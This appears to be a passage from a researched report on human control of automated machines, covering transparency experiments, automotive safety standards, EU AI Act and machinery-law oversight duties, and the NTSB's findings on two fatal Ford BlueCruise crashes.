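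An experiment with professionals has since strengthened the evidence for transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. Because the navigators' task was to interpret information, the experiment resembles the studies of proposals more than it resembles a long night watch.

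### How much do people want to know about an automated car?

Car buyers, unlike military operators, can ignore the display they are given, so it matters what they want from it. Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues (2025) began *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* with a small workshop in which participants imagined themselves in the driver's seat. In one scenario, another car cut in dangerously on a busy highway. In the other, their own car slowed to 20 kilometres an hour on an empty suburban street before they could see the reason, a school behind some trees.

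Participants chose the highest level of automation they felt comfortable with in each scene, from driving themselves to taking their eyes off the road. They also learned what information the car uses, then used sticky notes and a flip chart to design an interface. One design was as sparse as an ordinary satnav, and the other showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next.

The researchers then tested both designs online with 206 licensed drivers, each randomly assigned to one design. Participants saw still images of the same scenarios and chose what to do, such as checking their phone, putting their hands back on the wheel or taking over.

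The driving environment mattered much more than the display. The published figures imply that about 37 per cent of participants had control of the car when the other vehicle cut in on the highway, compared with 12 per cent when their own car slowed in the suburb. Participants who took over also tended to keep control. The amount of information displayed had no statistically significant effect on how people moved between relaxed, alert and in control. On the highway the p-value was 0.33, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the display had no effect. In the suburb it was 0.59. The paper's abstract lists transparency among the factors behind significant differences, but these tests do not support that claim.

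The overall test may obscure opposite effects in relaxed and alert participants. When the other car cut in, 34 per cent of relaxed participants with the detailed display chose to take over, compared with 20 per cent of those with the sparse one. Among participants who were already alert, the figures were 33 per cent with the detailed display and 52 per cent with the sparse one. These differences may be due to chance, but if they are real, they would partly cancel out in the overall result. Participants also faced no danger, since they were choosing from a list in front of a picture, and the study did not score whether taking over was the right decision. The results are therefore better evidence that people's wishes differ than that information makes no difference on the road.

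A car also communicates by the way it moves. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, treat predictable movement as a form of transparency towards other drivers, and it comes at a price. Drivers who learn that an automated car always gives way may stop letting it merge. Earlier control software dealt with this by making the car unpredictable. Mun and colleagues instead have the software minimise a weighted cost:

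*β × (cost of losing influence) + (1 − β) × (cost of losing trust)*

The software considers only influence over the other driver when β is 1, and only trust when β is 0. In repeated lane-merging tests, the proposed version performed about as well as the unpredictable ones and earned significantly more trust from users. But the higher trust does not show that drivers understood the car better, because the software chooses its movements partly to shape what they believe about it.

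### When seeing the workings makes people worse

The strongest evidence against simply showing users more information comes from a task that didn't involve a moving machine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model.

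The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two features of each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used eight. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, while for others it was a black box. A further group had no model. All the models gave identical predictions for the apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour between participants who had a model came from how the model was presented.

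Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. Ten apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

As expected, people who could see inside the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. On the unusual apartments, people who could see a model's workings were less likely to correct its mistakes than people who saw only a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US median, gave similar results.

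Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload is a more likely cause than greater trust in the model. They suggest that people busy with the model's arithmetic did not notice that the apartment was unusual. If seeing the workings had simply made people trust the model more, they should also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, and they did not. Two further experiments fit the overload explanation. When participants estimated the price before they saw the model, those who then saw its workings were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. When a line of text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the transparent display essentially disappeared.

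In later research on autonomous systems, none of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found that transparency made people less accurate in judging a machine's proposals. But the nuclear operators with separate displays of the agent's activities had a similar problem to the apartment buyers, noticing less about what the machine was working on when they had more information about the machine itself.

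The type of information may explain much of the disagreement. The apartment display showed the model's reasoning (level 2 of Chen's scheme) but not how reliable the prediction was for that particular apartment (level 3). A layperson can know that a formula adds a fixed amount for each bathroom without realizing that it fails when there are more bathrooms than bedrooms. The added line of text did draw attention to the odd case. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments were not designed to compare the levels, and a price estimate allows far more time for thought than a moving vehicle does.

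### Consequences for design

Designers should continuously show a machine's mode and current limits next to whatever the machine is acting on. Showing the mode guards against mode confusion. The nuclear experiments support placing status information beside the relevant component, and their less successful sequel suggests caution about using a separate screen. Chen and colleagues cite two experiments on showing limits. Neyedli and others found that people relied on automation more appropriately when the interface revealed its reliability. Rovira and others coloured each source of information behind a recommendation green, yellow or red according to its reliability. Under heavy demands, participants' performance fell less with the coloured aid than with the same aid uncoloured. Designers judge that a permanent display will also help a resident who has stopped looking at the panel, but this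 is not an experimental finding.

It is better to show the system's reasons on request than all the time. The apartment experiments show that permanent detail can distract people, and one design from the workshop on automated cars left most of it out. Neither the experiments nor the workshop compared explanations on request with explanations shown all the time, so this advice is an inference. But Chen and colleagues warn that when an operator leaves a menu, its details disappear and she has to remember them. The user should therefore be able to open the reason with one press, and it should stay visible while she decides.

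Surprising behaviour may be an exception. When a car slows on an empty street, a worried passenger can take over even though the car is behaving correctly. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, observe that people can perceive safe but unusual behaviour as dangerous if the vehicle's intention is unclear. They recommend transparency and feedback, based on earlier literature and expert analysis rather than a new experiment. A message such as "Slowing for a school ahead" would be enough, and the passenger should not have to ask for it.

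Alarms need ranking because they compete for the same attention. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) reports that in hospitals, dozens of values from several patients clutter the monitoring screens, a nearby emergency can occupy all the staff, and background noise can mask critical alarms. Frequent false alarms also teach people to disregard a system. If a flat uses the same tone for an open fridge and for smoke, its resident may learn to ignore both. These observations are a good reason to use fewer, clearly ranked alarms, but they do not test whether doing so helps, and experts still have to judge which alarm should come first.

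A system should also signal that it is losing a capability before the user has to act. The line of text about unusual apartments is the best experimental support for this, since it flagged a doubtful case before people answered. That experiment does not show how early a moving machine should give notice. Drivers sometimes miss a warning to take over, which is a reason to report a dirty camera or fading lane markings while the car can still drive itself.

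The notice should show what the machine will do next as well as what has failed. For an unmanned vehicle that loses radio contact, Chen and colleagues describe Kilgore and Voshell's proposal for a map that shows where contact was lost, where the vehicle was going, where its programming will now take it, and where it will go once contact returns. This is a design proposal rather than a tested result. The map would let an operator who can no longer steer the vehicle know where to expect it.

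## How do safety standards and laws require user control?

Manufacturers must obey the laws that cover their products, and must follow technical standards when a regulator or customer requires them. Some of these laws and standards require manufacturers to give people control over the machine. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, instead lets engineers set less demanding safety requirements for a car when its driver can cope with a malfunction.

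### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how engineers rate a possible malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales, leaving aside any safety mechanisms inside the system. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the driving situation occurs, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

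Controllability here means the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with ordinary training, to avoid the harm. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), engineers classify it by the probability that a representative driver can keep or regain control, or that other road users nearby can help prevent the accident. Under the standard's guidance, a hazard is C1 ("simply controllable") if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 ("normally controllable") if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer than 90 per cent could.

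The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the system. Engineers can find the level by adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Most low-risk combinations need no ASIL. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that inflates without reason and some self-steering failures as examples of ASIL D, the loss of brake lights as ASIL B, and the loss of both rear lights as ASIL A.

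### One hazard in three classes

Suppose a fault in a lane-keeping system steers a car towards oncoming traffic on a country road. A head-on collision can kill, so the severity is S3. People drive on such roads very often, so the exposure is E4. The required safety level then depends only on whether the engineers believe drivers could regain control in time to avoid a collision.

| Drivers who could avoid the collision | Class | Total | Required level |
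|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99 per cent | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| At least 90 but under 99 per cent | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| Under 90 per cent | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

The fault, the road and the car are the same in every row. The engineers lowered the requirements for the steering system by two levels because they took a more optimistic view of drivers.

If engineers overestimate how many drivers can correct a steering fault, more people will crash. For example, engineers who believe 99 per cent of drivers would correct the steering expect 10 collisions from 1,000 faults, but there will be 150 if only 85 per cent can. The faults may also be more common, because the manufacturer developed the system to a lower safety level.

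Checking the estimate takes many drivers. Even if every driver in a test avoids the collision, a carmaker needs 29 drivers to be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of all drivers would avoid it (0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05). To be equally confident that at least 99 per cent would, it needs 299. People who know they are being tested may also be more alert than in ordinary driving. Boeing made the same kind of estimate when it assumed how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS.

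ISO 26262 requires engineers to classify hazards conservatively, but the company that classifies a hazard also pays to meet any stricter safety level that results.

Automation makes an optimistic rating harder to defend, because a driver who seldom steers may be out of practice or looking elsewhere. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* predicts that some systems will move to higher ASILs as drivers become less available to help. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* would generally assign C3 from automation level 3 upwards, where the car drives itself under certain conditions. Its reason is that the person inside may be blind or may never have learned to drive. This is cautious for level 3, where the car can still ask a driver to take over, but it avoids relying on a takeover that may not happen.

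*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a broader idea of controllability for cars without an attentive driver. It replaces the driver's reaction with the system's own fallback capability ("transferability"), and the driver's understanding of the car with the ability of people outside to anticipate what it will do ("predictability"). The assessment would then include pedestrians. However, a manufacturer could overrate its fallback system, just as it could overrate its drivers under the older approach.

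### Foreseeable misuse in ISO 21448

A car can also endanger people when nothing in it has broken. Volkswagen's rain sensor, for example, stayed off after a restart by design. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that come from a system's limitations or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour.

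Engineers who apply ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They change the system or restrict its use until the known hazardous scenarios are safe enough, and they test in simulation and on the road to find the unknown ones.

Misuse can cause a hazard directly, for example when a driver switches on a motorway assistant in a street whose traffic lights the assistant cannot recognise. It can also make an existing hazard harder to control. A driver who should be watching the road may start reading a newspaper because the assistant has worked well for months. If many drivers do this, a hazard that engineers rated C2 under ISO 26262 may belong in C3.

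The manufacturer could make the car check a map before the assistant switches on, and fit a camera that detects when the driver looks away. Either measure is likely to prevent more misuse than a sentence in the manual, though neither will stop every driver.

The European Union's AI Act uses the same idea. Its amended version, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A manufacturer therefore cannot deal with a mistake it could have predicted simply by forbidding it.

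### Use error in IEC 62366-1

IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, defines use error in nearly the same way as ISO 9241-110 and treats such errors as part of normal use. Manufacturers therefore have to look for them and design against them.

Suppose a company develops a fall detector with a single button. Pressing it calls for help or, if a call is already in progress, cancels it. The company first describes who will use the device and where. Many users will be older people living alone, some with poor sight or stiff hands.

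It then identifies hazardous use scenarios, which are sequences of actions that could lead to harm. For example, a woman falls, and the device calls for help by itself. She doesn't know this, so she presses the button and cancels the call. This is mode confusion, because pressing the button would have been right if the device had been idle.

Next the company designs the interface to prevent the scenario. Separate buttons for calling and cancelling would remove the problem, while a warning label would work only if a frightened person on the floor remembered it. Designers test early versions with users and revise them, then have representative users work through the hazardous scenarios on the finished interface. If a participant makes a mistake, the company has to find out why and either change the design or justify the remaining risk.

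A final test with 15 participants reveals common errors better than rare ones. If one user in ten makes a particular error, there is a 21 per cent chance that no participant will make it. If one user in fifty makes it, the chance is 74 per cent. A company that relied on this test alone could easily miss a dangerous error, so it needs to look for hazardous scenarios beforehand.

The procedure in IEC 62366-1 suits untrained users better than a controllability rating, which estimates how many people will compensate for the machine's faults. The standard requires designers to look for ways the machine could lead people into mistakes, and then to observe some people using it.

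### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and sells or supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

Article 13 concerns information. Under its first paragraph, as the European Commission's *Article 13* page gives it, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The second paragraph requires instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. The third lists what they must contain:

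- (a) the provider's identity and contact details
- (b) the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, including its expected accuracy, what may reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger people
- (c) changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment
- (d) the human oversight measures, including aids for interpreting the output
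- (e) the computing resources, maintenance and updates it needs, and its expected lifetime
- (f) where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the first paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures in or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

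The fourth paragraph sets out what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table involve a hypothetical control-room engineer whose software recommends and makes changes to the electricity grid.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | She knows that the software performs poorly in storms |
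| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | She checks a recommendation even though the last fifty were right |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can tell a forecast from a measurement |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She keeps a power line running that the software wanted to switch off |
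| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops the software without cutting off a hospital |

Clause (e) requires the machine to be safe after it stops, which avoids a problem with simple off switches. The fifth paragraph requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications and has little to do with moving machines.

Article 14 deals mainly with information, one of the four conditions for effective control. Article 26 covers skill and authority by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time to respond. An engineer with three seconds to assess a shutdown arguably can't oversee it "effectively", but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

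These articles also do less for people at home than their wording might suggest. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a care company runs the system in a flat, the company is the deployer, and Article 13 entitles it to the instructions. The company could assign oversight to a call centre, and the resident might then be unable to understand or stop the system even though it is properly supervised.

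### Which systems are high-risk, and from when?

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The high-risk requirements would have applied from August 2026 in many cases, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

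| Sector | System | Position after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | AI that adjusts traffic lights | High-risk from 2 December 2027 |
| Mobility | AI safety component in a car | Vehicle law applies instead of Articles 13 and 14 |
| Smart grids | AI that supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown | High-risk from 2 December 2027 |
| Smart grids | AI that only forecasts demand | Not high-risk |
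| Logistics | AI safety component in a warehouse robot | Requirements to come through machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Assisted living | AI in a medical device that needs an independent assessment | High-risk from 2 August 2028 |
| Assisted living | AI that only adjusts lighting for comfort | Generally not high-risk |

Other laws cover part of this subject. UN vehicle rules set many of the requirements for cars, German law regulates how grid operators may limit the power heat pumps draw, and the EU has a separate law on platform work.

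Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the Omnibus's introductory text, systems solely for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. However, a company that describes its product as a convenience may still have to consider whether its failure would endanger people or property.

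In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A grid company could plausibly describe the same product as serving either purpose.

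The page also classes a tool that warns the control centre of coming outages as not high-risk, partly because a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks operators who have come to depend on the tool and miss a danger because it gave no warning. The Commission adds that the tool is only one of several safeguards, which is a better reason if the others work without it. In both cases, though, the software falls outside the rules on human oversight partly because a human makes the final decision.

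Older systems may stay in use for years. If a company has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers warehouse robots and other autonomous machines and applies from 20 January 2027. It does not cover cars, or household appliances that come under the EU's electrical safety or radio equipment directives.

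Section 3.2.4 of its third annex requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function through which a person receives information from the machine remotely. The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert her to present or impending danger that requires her to act. Through this function she may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. She may do so only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

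These rules are more specific than Article 14 about what the supervisor sees and deliberately limit what she can do. A person watching a camera feed from another building can safely stop a forklift more easily than steer it between shelves.

The regulation also requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt an autonomous machine so that it tells operators clearly what it is going to do and why. If one control can perform several actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to perform and ask for confirmation where necessary, which guards against mode confusion. An autonomous machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

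Manufacturers have to remove hazards by design if they can, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the risks that remain. They must also ensure that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. The ergonomic principles they have to take into account include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits Bainbridge's criticism of such work.

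The Omnibus removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Supporters regard this as a simplification. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says that the protection still exists but has moved.

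Critics worry about the interval and about what the Commission will write. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the interval "a two-year limbo" and argues that technical standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on supervision and stopping will apply during most of that time, so workers will have some protection, but they will lack the AI Act's additional requirements, such as those on automation bias.

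### Do oversight duties shift the blame?

In an influential 2022 paper, the technology policy scholar Ben Green criticised laws and policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and by shifting responsibility from the organisations that built and chose a system to the person overseeing it. Green proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses a system, and that the public should be able to review the decision.

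His cases involve decisions about people rather than moving machines, but the argument applies well to anyone who supervises a fast or very reliable machine. A fast machine leaves the supervisor little time to act, and a very reliable one gives her little practice because she rarely needs to intervene. If she fails, she could still be blamed because she had a stop button.

The AI Act requires the provider to enable the overseer to "remain aware" that she may rely too much on the system, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines this requirement and the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for dealing with the bias. An overseer who is aware of the bias may still lack the time to check a recommendation or a second source to check it against. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human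 oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

Better displays helped nuclear operators supervise automation in two experiments, so *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that such oversight works. But the results of those experiments depended on the interface and the task, so a law cannot create effective oversight merely by assigning someone to do it.

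Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 puts its main duty on the provider, which must make effective oversight possible, and that Article 26 requires the deployer to choose and equip the overseer. A worker who had no training, or no permission to press the stop button, could point to these articles if her employer blamed her. This reply is weaker for warehouse robots, because the Omnibus doesn't include Article 26 among the parts of the Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. Workplace safety law still requires employers to train their staff, but it doesn't repeat Article 26's requirement to give the overseer authority over the AI system.

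Another reply is to stop treating the person nearest the machine as the only one in control. In 2024, Calvert and colleagues proposed a method for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. If a designer turned out to have far more influence than the driver, it would be hard to justify putting most of the blame on the driver. The method only identifies the imbalance, so somebody still has to act on it.

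The AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe how overseers perform under them. Laux and Ruschemeier's analysis and the 2026 dispute over machinery concern only the content of the rules.

Medical device makers already have to test the finished interface with representative users, which is close to what Green recommends. Article 14 does not require this, but a provider could still run such a test. It could have ordinary control-room staff or warehouse workers deal with realistic failures, at both the start and the end of a dull shift, and count how many stop the machine in time. If most fail, the provider should change the machine before relying on anyone to supervise it.

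## How much control do drivers and passengers need?

The control a person needs in a car depends on her role in driving it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in levels, and that role differs at levels 2, 3 and 4. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At level 3, she may look away from the road but must resume driving when the car alerts her to do so. At level 4, the car drives itself within certain limits, such as the streets of one city, and everyone inside can be a passenger.

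| Role | What she must know | What she must be able to do | Who handles a sudden hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (level 2) | Which functions are on, what the car may fail to detect, what is happening on the road | Brake or steer at any moment without a request | The driver |
| Driver on call (level 3) | Whether the car is driving itself, and when it needs her back | Stay awake and in her seat, notice the request, take in the situation and drive | The car, until she takes over |
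| Passenger (level 4) | Where the car is going, why it has stopped, how to reach help | Change the destination, have the car stop, talk to someone, get out | The car |

The driver supervising a level 2 system has the most control, because she can override the car whenever she likes, but she also has the hardest job, because the car may fail without warning her. Carmakers nevertheless sell mostly level 2 systems. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the only more automated system available to American consumers was Mercedes' Drive Pilot, a level 3 system authorised on certain roads in California and Nevada.

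### Two fatal crashes with Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. On certain mapped motorways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel while a camera on the steering column monitors their gaze. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (HIR-26-02, 2026) covers two night-time crashes in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle.

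| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Braking or evasive steering | None by driver or car | None by driver or car |
| Likely distraction | Navigation screen | Mobile phone |
| Ford driver's impairment | Police found no signs | Alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis |
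| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station when he hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The road was straight and lit, and the San Antonio driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, though the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

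In Philadelphia, a driver had stopped behind a disabled car to help, and both men died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. On an empty road, she could have seen the stopped cars for about five seconds at her speed, or almost eight at the speed limit. She probably had less time, because a car ahead blocked her view until it swerved. The NTSB still concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time at least to begin avoiding them.

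The cars were also poor at recognising this kind of hazard. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual warned of other limits but not this one.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that should brake when the driver doesn't. It needed a confidence score of 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, to activate. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to respond in such conditions. The drivers were therefore the only effective safeguard, but both had stopped fulfilling that role.

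### How brief glances reset the distraction timer

Ford's driver monitoring system counted a driver as distracted once she had looked away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. It then showed a warning, usually with a chime. If she still didn't look up, the warnings became more urgent, and the car eventually braked to a crawl or a stop. But glancing at the road for just 0.2 seconds was normally enough to restart the count.

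Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds. In half a minute, she spends 28.8 seconds looking at the screen and 1.2 at the road, and never gets a warning. At 75 mph, the car travels about 160 metres during each look at the screen.

The San Antonio driver showed a milder version of this pattern in the last five seconds before the crash. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classed him as attentive throughout. He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

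Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, sets stricter criteria for its top ratings. The car must warn the driver if she looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or if her shorter looks away total 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only when she looks at the road for two seconds. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to drivers who keep repeating a pattern.

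| Repeated pattern | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s away, 0.2 s on the road | No warning | Warning after 3 s |
| 2 s away, 0.5 s on the road | No warning | Warning after 12 s |
| The San Antonio driver's last 5 s | No warning | Warning after about 12 s |

Research supports the longer reset. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and did not crash. Rare hazards are also harder to spot. When only 1 per cent of road scenes contained a hazard, people who glimpsed the scenes missed obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. A driver supervising an automated car is in much the same position, because she rarely needs to intervene.

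The Philadelphia case exposed a different weakness, which is that the system can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. The camera recorded the driver looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, and the system classed her as attentive with high confidence. Its only photograph shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a man look at a phone held there, the system classed his gaze as on the road every time. Euro NCAP's criteria include detecting a phone in that position.

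Even a camera that tracked a driver's eyes perfectly could not detect whether she understood what she saw. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle although they were looking at it. They had used very reliable automation for about half an hour, and many expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A driver can therefore watch the road with her hands on the wheel and still be wrong about what the car will do.

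The NTSB wants designers to keep drivers involved as well as monitor them. It cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on shared steering, in which the car yields to light pressure on the wheel and holds its lane a little less precisely. Drivers can feel this imperfection and stay more engaged. This only works if they keep their hands on the wheel, so a carmaker can't combine it with the hands-free driving that customers pay for.

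### Settings that removed protection

Drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, including its hands-free mode. Neither driver had turned it off, and leaving it on did not help them. The NTSB still objected to the setting because it removes a layer of protection when a driver may be paying less attention.

BlueCruise also did not require Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. The NTSB inferred that the Philadelphia driver was not using it. Even if she had been, she could have set it to allow 20 mph above the limit and still approached the stopped cars at 65 mph.

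These settings are a form of co-determination, since the driver chooses how fast the car drives and with what protection. To choose well, she needs to know how speed, darkness and stationary traffic affect the sensors, which the manual did not fully explain. The NTSB doubts that drivers can judge this. Ford itself had limited the driver's choice in another respect by restricting hands-free mode to mapped roads, which the NTSB praised.

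### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB made six recommendations:

- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines on designing level 2 systems, including maximum speeds and which safety functions must be on.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, should require these cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
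- NHTSA should require them to record data such as driver alerts, faults and whether the automation was available.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and warns early enough.
- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and set speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities and the road.

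The data recommendations matter because Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford told CNN it would take them "under serious consideration" and pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That finding is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the monitoring system worked as Ford had designed it and the NTSB objects to the design.

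### What carmakers' own studies found

Ford had evidence before launch that drivers misunderstood this kind of automation. *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (The Wall Street Journal, February 2026) describes confidential studies from 2018 and 2019 that Ford later gave to NHTSA.

In the 2018 study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise on a highway in Michigan. Of these drivers, 80 per cent did not notice the system's first signal to take the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later warnings. One in four wrongly believed that the system would bring the car back if it strayed out of its lane.

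A year later, Ford tested its own system in development on a highway in California. Sixty per cent of drivers held the same false belief about returning to the lane. More than half failed to press the correct cruise-control button. When a simulated event required them to take the wheel, 10 per cent did not respond to the first prompts.

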